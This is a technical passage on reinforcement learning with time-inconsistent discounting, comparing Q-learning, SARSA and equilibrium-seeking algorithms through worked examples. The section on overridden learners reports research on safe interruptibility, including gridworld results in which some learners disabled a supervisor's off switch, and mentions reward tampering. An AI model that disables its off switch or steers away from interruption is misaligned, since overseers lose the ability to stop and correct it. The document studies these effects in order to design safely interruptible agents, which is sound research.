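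Moghimi and colleagues give the corresponding rule for discrete time steps:

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + (D(t+1)/D(t)) · expected value of [the maximum over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′,a′)]

For k = 1, the ratio D(t+1)/D(t) rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the ratio is βγ at the first step and γ at every later step, so only the first action needs a special rule.

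Moghimi and colleagues cap this ratio below 1 for tasks without an end, because the usual convergence argument fails as the ratio approaches 1. Discounting is exponential once the ratio reaches the cap. The best plan for an agent that maximises its expected return is then a series of time-dependent steps followed by an ordinary exponential-discounting policy.

Their practical algorithm uses many exponential values, as Fedus and colleagues do, but changes the weights as time passes. If component i starts with weight w_i, its weight after t steps is proportional to w_i · γ_i^t. For example, if two components with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 start with equal weights, the first has 5 per cent of the total weight after five steps. All the components learn from the same next action, the one with the highest combined value, so they assume the same later policy.

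### Results on Atari

Moghimi and colleagues tested this agent on 50 Atari games with k = 0.05 and ten discount factors. Each result is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

They compared it with four other agents. Two used hyperbolic discounting with fixed weights, as Fedus and colleagues' agent did, and one of these also received the elapsed time as an input. The other two acted on a single exponential discount factor. One learned values for all ten factors but acted only on the largest, while the other learned values only for γ = 0.99.

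| Compared with | Receives elapsed time | Games in which the new agent did better | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | yes | 33 | 8.02% | 15.73% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | no | 39 | 18.14% | 39.89% |
| Ten discount factors, acts on the largest | no | 36 | 17.0% | not reported |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | no | 40 | 51.3% | not reported |

Moghimi and colleagues report only medians for the exponential agents because some of their scores were close to zero, which makes percentage gains extremely large. The median of 17.0 per cent excludes one game in which the other agent scored zero.

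The first row is the fairest test of the changing weights, because both agents know the elapsed time. The gain is less than half that in the second row, so knowing the time probably accounts for some of the larger gain. If the two agents were equally good and the games were independent, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. Results for individual games are less reliable, because each game has only three seeds.

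Moghimi and colleagues trained their agents for 10 million steps, a fifth of the usual length, and left out some particularly difficult games. They calculated scores from clipped rewards, which limit how much any single event can count, and did not aim for the best possible scores.

The experiment does not show directly that the agent serves its first self better, because the scores appear to be total clipped rewards without hyperbolic discounting. The changing weights also make the agent more farsighted as a game goes on, which could raise its total score whether or not it follows the first self's plan. An exponential agent that receives the elapsed time would help separate these explanations, but neither exponential agent in the comparison receives it.

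Moghimi and colleagues also simulated an investor saving for two goals over 30 periods, with the later goal worth twice as much. The investor achieved the earlier goal in 44 per cent of runs with hyperbolic discounting and k = 0.05, compared with 28 per cent with exponential discounting and γ = 0.99. Greater impatience is enough to explain this difference, which they interpret as a preference reversal. Under the hyperbolic weights, a reward at period 30 counts for 70 per cent as much as an equal reward at period 15, compared with 86 per cent with γ = 0.99. An exponential discounter with γ of about 0.977 would also have a ratio of 70 per cent.

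### Whose preferences the plan serves

Moghimi and colleagues describe their policy as optimal "under the assumption of pre-commitment". Like Eshwar's plan and Schultheis and colleagues' time-dependent policy, it maximises the return as weighted by the first self. If the agent's later selves have sliding hyperbolic preferences, the policy makes the day-31 self wait for the $110 even though that self would rather take the $100.

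An observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether such a conflict exists, because an agent with anchored hyperbolic weights would act the same way even though all its selves would agree with the plan. The result also depends on when the designer starts the clock, since restarting it on day 31 makes that day's self the first self.

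## What Q-learning and SARSA assume about the agent's later actions

An agent that learns from experience, instead of planning from a known model, still has to estimate the value of each action, which depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms, make different assumptions about those later actions. The difference resembles the one between naive and sophisticated agents.

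### The two update rules

Q-learning and SARSA are forms of temporal-difference learning, the method in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and moves Q(s,a) towards a target, which is r plus the discounted estimate for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

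The rule for Q-learning is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · (the maximum over a′ of Q(s′,a′)) − Q(s,a)]

and the rule for SARSA is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

In the SARSA rule, a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′. The name comes from the sequence the rule uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

The two targets differ only when the agent takes an action other than the one it currently estimates to be best. A learning agent sometimes has to do this to learn what the other actions lead to. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

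Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows a more exploratory one. SARSA is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong attribute both labels to the choice of the next action, a′, in the update target.

### The cliff walk

In a textbook example of the effect, an agent has to cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and ε is 0.1.

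Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. This route would give a return of −13 if the agent never explored. But a tenth of the agent's actions are random, and a quarter of those move it down, so it has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each of the ten squares along the edge, or about 22 per cent per crossing.

SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. The route along the top row takes 17 steps, four more than the route along the edge, but the risk of falling from the edge lowers the expected return by about 10 · 0.025 · 100 = 25 per crossing. While exploration continues at the same rate, SARSA's return settles at around −25 per episode and Q-learning's at around −50.

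A single update shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the agent steps right along the edge to a square that is ten steps from the goal. Its estimates there are −10 for going right and −113 for going down, which makes it fall and start again. Its estimate for the step it just took is −11. If its next action is a random step down, Q-learning still uses the −10, so its target is −11 and the estimate doesn't change. SARSA uses the −113, so its target is −114 and, with α = 0.1, its estimate falls from −11 to −21.3. The estimate recovers over the following safe crossings, but on average it stays below Q-learning's.

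Expected SARSA replaces the estimated value of the single action a′ with the average estimate over all the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. This removes the noise from sampling a′. If the average uses the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, the rule becomes Q-learning. Expected SARSA and Q-learning therefore differ only in the policy they assume for the next step.

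### The parallel with planning

The naive planner and Q-learning both value the next state as if the agent will take the best action there. For the naive planner, that is the action it would like its later self to take, and for Q-learning, it is the action with the highest estimated value. The sophisticated planner uses the action its later self will take, and SARSA uses the action the agent has taken, even if it isn't the best one.

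On the cliff, the Q-learning agent is like a naive planner because it keeps choosing a route that would be best if the agent always followed it, but it keeps failing to do so. The SARSA agent gives up that route because it cannot rely on its own later steps, which is also why a sophisticated agent turns down a plan.

But the agent on the cliff doesn't have time-inconsistent preferences. To test whether the parallel holds for an agent that does, we need versions of Q-learning and SARSA that use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and a problem in which the agent's present and future selves disagree about what to do.

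### A problem with two states

Eshwar and colleagues use a small example with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. In state 1, the agent chooses between two actions:

- Action a1 pays nothing and leads to state 2.
- Action a2 pays 2 and leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

In state 2 the agent has no choice. It receives 17 and returns to state 1.

The agent must weigh 2 units now against a better chance of getting 17 at the next step. The better choice depends on what its later selves will do in state 1.

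| What later selves do in state 1 | Value of a1 now | Value of a2 now | Better action now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 18.89 | 19.00 | a2 |
| Always a2 | 16.86 | 16.71 | a1 |
| Each action half the time | 18.00 | 18.00 | equal |

These values can be calculated from the rewards and probabilities. If later selves always take a1, the exponentially discounted values of the states satisfy V(1) = 0.8 · V(2) and V(2) = 17 + 0.8 · V(1), so V(1) = 37.78 and V(2) = 47.22. Taking a1 now is worth 0.5 · 0.8 · 47.22 = 18.89, and taking a2 is worth 2 + 0.5 · 0.8 · (37.78 + 47.22)/2 = 19.00. For the second row, Eshwar and colleagues print 16.83 and 16.77, but the same calculation gives 16.86 and 16.71.

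The preferred action changes because later behaviour affects how much more state 2 is worth than state 1. If later selves take a1, the difference is 9.44. Choosing a2 now brings a 50 per cent chance of missing this gain, an expected discounted loss of 1.89, which is less than the reward of 2 from a2. If later selves take a2, they may stay longer in state 1, so the difference rises to 10.71. The expected loss from choosing a2 now is then 2.14, which is more than the reward.

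The first self most prefers to take a2 once and a1 on every later visit, a plan worth 19.00. A precommitted agent follows this plan. A naive agent restarts it on every visit to state 1, so it always takes a2 and gets 16.71.

Even without discounting, the naive agent earns less per step in the long run than an agent that always takes a1. An agent that always takes a1 alternates between rewards of 0 and 17, for an average of 8.5 per step. The naive agent spends two steps in state 1 for every one in state 2, so it averages (2 + 2 + 17)/3 = 7.

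Taking each action half the time is an equilibrium policy because both actions are then worth 18.00 to the current self. It is the only equilibrium in which every self uses the same rule. Eshwar and colleagues point out that an agent can end up at 16.71 without being naive. A self that understands the problem may still take a2 because it wrongly assumes that later selves will show more restraint.

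### A Q-learning rule for quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Replacing γ with βγ in Q-learning's target produces an ordinary exponential discounter with a factor of 0.4, because the update applies β again at every step. A reward two steps away then has the weight β²γ² instead of βγ². In the two-state problem, this agent values a1 at 8.10 and a2 at 7.67 and always takes a1, which none of the three types of agent does.

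Eshwar solves this by keeping two tables. The quasi-hyperbolic value of an action can be rewritten by splitting the immediate reward into two parts:

r + β(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = (1 − β)r + β(r + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The last bracket is the ordinary exponentially discounted return. The agent therefore learns exponential values Z by standard Q-learning, with the target

r + γ · (the maximum over b of Z(s′,b))

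and learns the quasi-hyperbolic values Q with the target

(1 − β)r + βZ(s,a)

For the two-state problem, the tables converge to these values in state 1:

| Table | a1 | a2 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 37.78 | 36.00 | a1 |
| Q | 18.89 | 19.00 | a2 |

Precommitted and naive agents learn in the same way but choose actions differently. A precommitted agent uses Q to choose its first action and Z to choose all later ones, while a naive agent uses Q at every step.

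This is the closest match between Q-learning and naive planning. Maximizing Z(s′,b) over b gives the action today's self wants its next self to take, while maximizing Q(s′,b) would give the action the next self will want when it gets there. The rule uses only Z to look ahead, so it computes Q-values as if later selves will take a1, even if the agent takes a2 every time.

Eshwar proves that both tables converge to the correct values if rewards are bounded and the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. The agent doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities. However, the algorithm draws a sample next state for every state-action pair in each round, which in practice requires a simulator. In the shop example from the previous section, the algorithm found the same plan as a calculation with full knowledge of demand.

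### A SARSA rule for quasi-hyperbolic discounting

The SARSA version learns the quasi-hyperbolic value W(s,a) of the policy the agent is following. Its target is

r − (1 − β)γr′ + γW(s′,a′)

where r′ is the reward for the next action a′. The middle term is a correction. W(s′,a′) is a value from the next self's point of view, so it counts r′ in full. Multiplying by γ gives r′ a weight of γ, but today's self gives it only βγ, so the rule subtracts the difference. All the later rewards already have the right weights.

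The rule gives the correct values when the policy is fixed. For example, if the agent always takes a1, W is 32.11 in state 2. The target for a1 in state 1 is then 0 − 0.5 · 0.8 · 17 + 0.8 · 32.11 = 18.89, which matches the table above.

When the agent uses W to improve its policy, it can keep switching between actions. Ordinary SARSA makes the action with the highest estimate more likely. Suppose the agent always takes a1 and has learned the values of doing so. W is then 19.00 for a2 and 18.89 for a1, so the agent switches to a2. After it has learned the values of always taking a2, W is 16.71 for a2 and 16.86 for a1, so it switches back. Each switch would be an improvement only if the agent's later behaviour stayed the same, but the switch changes that behaviour.

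With exponential discounting, switching to an action with a higher value under the current policy never lowers the policy's overall value. Here, switching from a1 to a2 on every visit lowers it from 18.89 to 16.71.

Smaller updates stop the estimates from jumping back and forth but don't yield the equilibrium policy. Eshwar and colleagues found that, in the limit of small updates, the estimates for both actions approach 18.00, their value when the agent chooses each action half the time. The agent can't infer the right mixture from two equal estimates, and breaking the tie in favor of either action leads to a policy that its selves would want to abandon. Their algorithm therefore learns the action probabilities separately from the value estimates.

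How common this flipping is depends on β. In the two-state problem it happens only if β is between about 0.467 and 0.529.

| β | Best reply if later selves take a1 | Best reply if later selves take a2 | Result of repeated improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | a2 | a2 | always a2 |
| 0.5 | a2 | a1 | flips |
| 0.7 | a1 | a1 | always a1 |

In the two-state problem, the naive agent and the SARSA-style learner both always take a2 at β = 0.3 and a1 at β = 0.7. They behave differently only in the narrow range of β where the learner does not settle on one action.

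A sophisticated agent can also do better than equal mixing at β = 0.5 if its selves take a1 at even steps and a2 at odd steps. Starting in state 1 at an even step, the agent takes a1, reaches state 2, and is back in state 1 at the next even step, which is worth 18.89. If the self at the even step takes a2 instead, the agent may still be in state 1 at the odd step, where the next self would also take a2, so deviating is worth only 18.48. A self in state 1 at an odd step prefers a2 (18.58 against 18.05), so the alternating policy is an equilibrium. A learner with one entry per state and action can't find this policy, because its entries don't distinguish even steps from odd ones.

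The SARSA-style target can also be used off-policy. Eshwar uses the same correction to evaluate a given plan from actions that another policy generated. The algorithm draws a′ from the plan it is evaluating, and weights each update by the plan's probability of taking the first action divided by the other policy's probability of taking it. In a test on the shop example with entirely random orders as data, the estimates converged to the true values. An agent that knew how its later selves would behave could therefore estimate the consequences without having behaved that way itself.

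### Learners whose actions someone overrides

For today's self, a later self with different preferences has much the same effect as an operator who replaces the planned action. Research on learners whose actions are sometimes overridden is therefore another test of the parallel. In these studies, the agent discounts exponentially and its preferences never change.

Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it back inside. The designers want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that the shutdowns don't lead it to avoid going out.

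A simplified version of their proof shows how Q-learning and SARSA differ. An agent with γ = 0.5 can get a reward of 0.9 at every step where nobody interferes, for a discounted return of 1.8. It can also go to a place where the reward is 1 per step, but there someone makes it take an unrewarded action at least half of the time.

| Option | Value if nobody interferes | Value with interference |
|---|---|---|
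| Stay for 0.9 per step | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Go for 1 per step | 2 | less than 1.75 |

Q-learning converges to the values in the middle column, where going has the higher value, while SARSA converges to those in the last column, where staying does. Both results require that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so the interruptions cannot be certain from the outset. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability of interruption slowly towards its final level.

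"Safely Interruptible Agents" shows that a small change to SARSA keeps interruptions from affecting the policy it learns. In this variant, Safe SARSA, the agent updates its estimates using a next action a′ drawn from its own policy, even if an interruption made it take a different action. Safe SARSA then converges to the same policy as Q-learning.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends these results to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including mechanical faults and damage the agent does to itself. It distinguishes two generalisations of SARSA: virtual SARSA, which draws a′ from the agent's own policy, as Safe SARSA does, and empirical SARSA, which uses the action that took place as a′.

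| Learner | Next action in the target | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | Acts as if there were no overrides |
| Virtual SARSA | Drawn from its own policy | Acts as if there were no overrides |
| Empirical SARSA | The one that took place | Allows for later overrides, but not for one of its current action |
| Evolution strategies | None | Allows for all overrides |

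Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, rather than estimating the values of single actions. If an override changes a policy's total reward, it can therefore affect whether that policy is kept.

Empirical SARSA comes closest to the sophisticated planner, which controls its present action and takes the later ones as given. It also has a similar difficulty. Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges if some policy is greedy with respect to its own values, but that such a policy may not exist. In their counterexample, a bad action replaces one of the agent's options whenever the policy is certain to choose that option. As in the two-state problem, adopting any greedy policy changes the values that made that policy look best.

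One experiment used a grid where the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal. Drinking gives a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves are random and it has trouble reaching the goal. Q-learning and virtual SARSA learned to drink because they estimate the value of the path beyond the whisky as if none of their moves there would be random. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies learned to go around the whisky. The learners split the same way in another grid, where a supervisor could stop the agent. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone, while the other two learned to disable it.

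Ignoring later overrides is therefore an advantage in one grid and a fault in the other, and no learner in the experiment behaved well in both.

The difference between Q-learning and SARSA comes from which next action the target contains. The designers of the whisky test had suspected that it came from on-policy versus off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt show that this doesn't predict the result, since virtual SARSA is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. Eshwar's evaluation method supports the same conclusion because, although it is off-policy, it can value any later behaviour, including behaviour the current self would not choose.

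Q-learning also learns to avoid the whisky if the designer records the move the agent chose as its action and treats the drunken stumble as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that this requires the override to depend only on the policy's choice in the current state. Similarly, a sophisticated planner treats its later selves' choices as facts about the world rather than as part of its own plan.

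### Limits of the parallel

An agent with a single exponential discount factor has no change of preference to foresee. On the cliff edge, it always prefers going right to falling, and it steps down only when the exploration rule picks that move at random. SARSA accounts for these random moves as it would for a slippery floor. Lattimore and Hutter's result on time-consistent preferences implies that a naive and a sophisticated planner with these preferences would choose the same route. Taking its own behaviour into account therefore isn't enough to make a SARSA agent sophisticated in the economists' sense.

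SARSA also predicts later behaviour from past behaviour, so it doesn't account for a change in behaviour it hasn't yet experienced. Suppose an agent with γ = 1 repeatedly faces a choice between $100 at one step and $110 at the next. Beforehand, it can give up $6 of the later payment to have the $100 option removed, which leaves it with $104. During training β is 1, so the agent always waits, and it learns that leaving the choice open is worth $110. When β then drops to 0.5, the agent takes the $100 each time, because it values the $110 at only $55.

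A sophisticated planner that knew about the change would pay the $6 immediately. A SARSA-style learner with α = 0.1 still estimates the value of leaving the choice open at 110. The estimate falls to 109 after one more round and 108.1 after two. It doesn't drop below 104 until the ninth round, and until then the learner behaves like a naive agent.

An agent that learns from its past behaviour doesn't need to know its own β. But if a change happens only once, such as the switch from paper clips to staples, the agent has no earlier rounds to learn from. This matters for the agents in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which judge the future by their current reward function and may or may not allow for how a new one will change their actions.

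Finally, the difference between ordinary Q-learning and SARSA disappears as exploration dies out. Orseau and Armstrong list the usual conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but explores less and less, so that its policy becomes greedy in the limit.

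Under these conditions, both algorithms converge to the optimal policy. In the cliff example, the risk of falling while walking along the edge lowers the expected return by about 250ε per crossing. Walking one row further up lowers it by 2, because the route is two steps longer. Once ε is below about 0.008, the edge is the better route even for an agent that accounts for its own exploratory moves, so SARSA switches back to it.

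When preferences are time-inconsistent, the two kinds of learner behave differently even without exploration. In the two-state problem with β = 0.5, an agent that consults Eshwar's Q table at every step keeps taking a2 no matter how rarely it explores, while greedy improvement with the SARSA-style target keeps switching between a1 and a2.

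## Learning algorithms for sophisticated agents

Standard learning algorithms use dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. A sophisticated agent can't use this method unchanged, because the values its future self will use to choose actions don't reflect its current preferences.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Ordinary dynamic programming passes one number per state back to the previous time step. This works for an exponential discounter because today's self gives every later reward γ times the weight that tomorrow's self gives it. Today's self can therefore multiply tomorrow's value by γ without knowing which rewards make up that value.

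No single factor works for a sliding hyperbolic discounter. In the earlier example, an agent with k = 1 per day chooses on day 2 between a reward of 2 that day and a reward of 3.5 on day 3.

| Reward | Value to the day-2 self | Value to the day-1 self | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on day 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3.5 on day 3 | 1.75 | 1.17 | 2/3 |

If the day-1 self simply halved the day-2 self's values, it would value the later reward at 0.88 instead of 1.17.

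Policy iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, also fails. It calculates the values of the current policy, switches to actions with higher values, and repeats. Under exponential discounting, a switch that raises the value at one step never lowers it at another. In this example, an agent that plans to wait for the reward of 3.5 can switch to the reward of 2, which the day-2 self prefers because it values them at 1.75 and 2. But the switch lowers the plan's value to the day-1 self from 1.17 to 1.

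### One value for each self and date

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) solves the first problem by keeping later rewards separate. Let r_t^{τ,m}(s,a) be the expected reward at date m, as weighted by the self at time τ, if the agent takes action a in state s at time t and then follows its policy.

While the evaluating self stays the same, the ordinary recursion works for every later date m:

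r_t^{τ,m}(s,a) = expected value of r_{t+1}^{τ,m}(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy gives in the next state s′. The self at time t can then find the value of an action by adding up its own terms, r_t^{t,m}, over all dates m. Lesmana and Pun write this sum as a correction to the next self's value:

Q_t(s,a) = r_t^{t,t}(s,a) + expected value of Q_{t+1}(s′,a′) − the sum over m > t of [expected value of r_{t+1}^{t+1,m}(s′,a′) − r_t^{t,m}(s,a)]

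The last sum removes the extra weight that the next self gives to each later reward. In the example, the day-2 self takes the reward of 2 and values it at 2. The day-1 self values it at half that, so the correction is 1 and continuing to day 2 is worth 0 + 2 − 1 = 1.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting requires a correction only for the reward at the next step, so the SARSA-style rule from the previous section needs just one table of values.

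### Backward policy iteration

Lesmana and Pun's algorithm, backward policy iteration, is for tasks with a last step. It works as follows:

1. Start with any policy, and go to the last step.
2. Calculate the value of each action in each state to the self at this step, given the actions already chosen for later steps.
3. In each state, switch to an action with a strictly higher value than the current one, if there is one. Otherwise, keep the current action.
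4. Use the resulting actions to update the expected rewards at this and later dates, as weighted by each earlier self.
5. Move back one step and repeat from step 2, until the first step is done.
6. If any action changed during this pass, start another from the last step. If not, stop.

When the algorithm stops, no self has a better action, so the policy is an equilibrium policy. Lesmana and Pun show that it stops by comparing policies from the last step backwards. If a pass changes the policy, the self at the latest changed step must have gained, because everything after that step is the same as before. The algorithm can therefore never return to an earlier policy, and since there are finitely many states and actions, it must eventually stop.

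If each self always switches to its best action, the algorithm is the same as backward induction, and the first pass finds the equilibrium while the second confirms it. The more general version is useful when there are too many actions to compare, such as when an action can be any number in a range. The algorithm can then limit its search to actions near the current one, but it may stop at a policy that no self can improve with a small change, even though a large one would help.

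The rule of keeping the current action in a tie matters more than in ordinary dynamic programming. Suppose the later reward is 4 instead of 3.5, so the day-2 self is indifferent between taking 2 and waiting for 4. The day-1 self values these rewards at 1 and 1.33. If it can also take 1.1 immediately, it will do so when it expects the day-2 self to take the 2, but not when it expects the day-2 self to wait. If the day-2 action kept switching, the day-1 action would switch too, and the algorithm would never stop. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the one the algorithm finds can depend on its starting policy.

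Lesmana and Pun also give a version that learns from experience. The agent completes an episode with some random exploration, then works back through it from the last step, moving its estimates towards what it observed. Their convergence proofs cover only the exact algorithm.

### A test on an investor

Lesmana and Pun tested a related actor-critic method, which stores the policy (the actor) separately from the value estimates (the critic) and adjusts both gradually.

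The agent starts with wealth of 1 and divides it between a stock and a safe asset at 100 dates over a year. It maximises its expected final wealth minus 0.6 times its variance. The time inconsistency comes from the variance, not from discounting, because the agent counts tomorrow's price change as a risk today but will already know it tomorrow.

In one test, the stock had an expected return of 20 per cent and a volatility of 30 per cent, and the safe asset paid 2 per cent. At the last date, the equilibrium policy is to hold

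(0.20 − 0.02)/(1.2 · 0.3²) = 1.67

in the stock, with borrowed money making up the difference. The holding is almost the same at earlier dates. This implies a mean return of about 32 per cent and a standard deviation of about 50 per cent. The trained agent's figures were about 35 and 50 per cent.

Lesmana and Pun made the task easier by starting the value estimates close to their true values and giving the agent the formula for how values depend on wealth and the stock holding. The agent only had to estimate the unknown numbers in that formula at the last step, and could calculate the rest. The test also didn't use the separate estimates for rewards on different dates, because only final wealth counts.

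### Learning without a model or a last step

Eshwar and colleagues developed an algorithm for quasi-hyperbolic discounting in tasks without an end. It is model-free, so it learns from sampled outcomes without knowing the environment's probabilities. It searches for an equilibrium policy in which every self uses the same rule, which may include random choices.

The algorithm keeps a table W of quasi-hyperbolic values and a table θ of action preferences. In each state, it chooses an action with probability proportional to e^θ(s,a). In every round, it samples a next state and a next action for each state-action pair, and updates both tables:

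W(s,a) ← W(s,a) + a_n · [r − (1 − β)γr′ + γW(s′,a′) − W(s,a)]

θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + b_n · [W(s,a) − the policy's average of W in state s]

The first line is the SARSA-style rule. The bracket in the second line estimates an action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average choice. Suppose two actions have equal preferences but estimated values of 18.89 and 19.00. Their advantages are −0.055 and +0.055. With b_n = 1, the update raises the probability of the better action from 50 to about 53 per cent.

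Both step sizes shrink over time, but a_n shrinks faster, so the values eventually change much more slowly than the policy. Actor-critic methods usually update the values faster than the policy. Because the values are nearly constant here, the policy can concentrate on the actions that currently look best, and the values then drift towards that policy's values. In the two-state problem with β = 0.5, this drift always favours the action that currently looks worse, so the estimates settle where the two actions have equal value.

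### Advantage and gradient

Many reinforcement-learning methods adjust the policy along the gradient of its value, the direction that raises the value fastest. Under exponential discounting, following either the advantage or the gradient leads to the optimal policy. Eshwar and colleagues show that the two point in different directions under quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

The advantage has two parts:

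(1 − β) · (advantage in immediate reward) + β · (advantage in exponentially discounted value)

The gradient contains the same two parts, but it scales the second according to how often the agent will visit the state. This is because every self shares the policy, so changing it in a state changes what the agent does on every later visit. The advantage, by contrast, measures only what today's self gains by deviating once.

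In the two-state problem, the advantages are zero when the agent takes each action half the time, so an algorithm that follows them stays at this equilibrium. The gradient there points towards taking a1 more often, because always taking a1 is worth 18.89 instead of 18.00. Following the gradient therefore leads to the best fixed rule, which the agent's selves would not keep to voluntarily.

Lesmana and Pun give each time step its own policy parameters, which lets them use gradients. Adjusting one step's parameters changes only the action of the self at that step, so the gradient measures the effect of a deviation by that self alone.

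### What convergence would guarantee

Eshwar and colleagues prove that their algorithm's value estimates stay bounded if rewards are bounded and the step sizes shrink suitably. They also prove that if the values and the policy both converge, the policy is an equilibrium and the values are correct for it. They do not prove that the algorithm converges, or say which equilibrium it will find if there are several.

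The algorithm was tested on an inventory problem in which a shop can hold two items. Each item costs 500 to buy and sells for 900, and each unsold item costs 50 a day to store. Customers want no items with probability 0.3, one with probability 0.2 and two with probability 0.5. The discount parameters are β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9.

Over several runs, the algorithm found three different equilibria. The table compares them with the policy a gradient method found and with what a naive owner would do.

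| Policy | Order when the shop is empty | Order with one item in stock | Value of ordering one when empty | Value of ordering two when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium 1 | one (53%) or two (47%) | none (53%) or one (47%) | 1,053 | 1,053 |
| Equilibrium 2 | one (80%) or two (20%) | one | 1,040.5 | 1,040.5 |
| Equilibrium 3 | one (30%) or two (70%) | none | 1,064.1 | 1,064.1 |
| Gradient method | two | one | 1,235.5 | 1,228 |
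| Naive owner | one | none | 830.5 | 839.6 |

The gradient method's policy has a higher value than any of the equilibria, but an owner who expects later selves to follow it would rather order one item today. If later selves always stock just one item, ordering two today is better, because on a day when customers buy nothing, tomorrow's self starts with two items whether it wants them or not. Ordering two is therefore a weak form of commitment, and it is worth the cost only if later selves would otherwise stock too little.

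For an owner who can't bind later selves, the equilibria are still worth about a quarter more than the naive policy.

### Rewarding randomness

In these examples, a self's best action can change abruptly when its later selves change their behaviour only slightly. Entropy regularisation smooths out these jumps by rewarding the agent for choosing at random. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy of the choice is

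H = −(the sum over actions of π(a) · ln π(a))

The entropy H of a self's action probabilities is zero if it always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Each self gets a bonus of λH, where λ is a positive number. Its best response is then to choose each action with probability proportional to e^(value/λ).

When two actions are worth 18.89 and 19.00, the agent chooses the better one with a probability of about 53 per cent if λ = 1, 75 per cent if λ = 0.1, and more than 99.99 per cent if λ = 0.01. Without the bonus, the probability of choosing an action would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as it became the better one.

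Because the probabilities now change smoothly, a fixed-point theorem can show that an equilibrium exists. Cao and Wang use this approach to extend an earlier existence proof from finitely many states to infinitely many. They limit how fast rewards can grow and assume that the agent tends to return from distant states. They also assume that the discount weights have a finite sum, which rules out hyperbolic discounting with weights 1/(1 + kt).

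### When policy iteration converges

Cao and Wang also study policy iteration with the entropy bonus. The algorithm starts with an estimate of the value of later selves' behaviour. In each round, it calculates every self's best response to that estimate, then replaces the estimate with the value of following the new policy.

They prove that this converges exponentially under sufficiently strong discounting. The discount function must be a weighted average of exponential ones. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting qualifies because it is an average of a discount factor of 0, with weight 1 − β, and a discount factor of γ, with weight β. If ρ is the largest discount factor in the average, each round multiplies the error by at most

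q = ρC₁/(λ(1 − ρC₀))

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the problem. The proof requires ρC₀ and q to be below 1.

The entropy bonus involves a trade-off. After n rounds, the most a self could gain by deviating in the original problem, without the bonus, is limited by a constant multiple of

λ(1 + |ln λ|) + q^(n−1) · (the initial error)

with an additional factor for distant states. Making λ smaller reduces the first term but increases q. For a given discount function, λ can't become arbitrarily small without pushing q above 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an arbitrarily accurate equilibrium.

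In a simulation with six states, λ = 2.5 and an equal mixture of discount factors 0.85 and 0.10, the difference between successive estimates shrank roughly exponentially. Cao and Wang present this as an example of strong discounting but do not calculate whether it meets the theorem's condition.

### A two-step cycle

With weak discounting, policy iteration can fail even if there is only one equilibrium. Cao and Wang's counterexample has two states. In the bad state, the agent receives a penalty of 2 at every step. It also chooses a probability a of escaping to a state where it stays forever without further penalties, and this choice adds a penalty of 4a. The discount function is an equal mixture of the factors 0.99 and 0.01, which is almost the same as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. The entropy bonus is small, with λ = 0.01.

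An agent that escapes immediately pays 6. If it expects its next self to do so, waiting costs only 2 now plus about half of 6 later, for a total of 5, so it waits. If it expects its later selves to stay in the bad state, waiting costs far more, so it escapes immediately. Policy iteration alternates between these two responses:

| Round | Estimated value of being in the bad state at the next step | Average probability of escaping in response |
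|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 2 | −81.7 | 99.99% |
| 3 | −3.04 | 1.0% |
| 4 | −50.6 | 99.98% |
| 5 | −3.04 | 1.0% |

Hu and Zhou's reflecting agent alternates for the same reason when it has no deadline.

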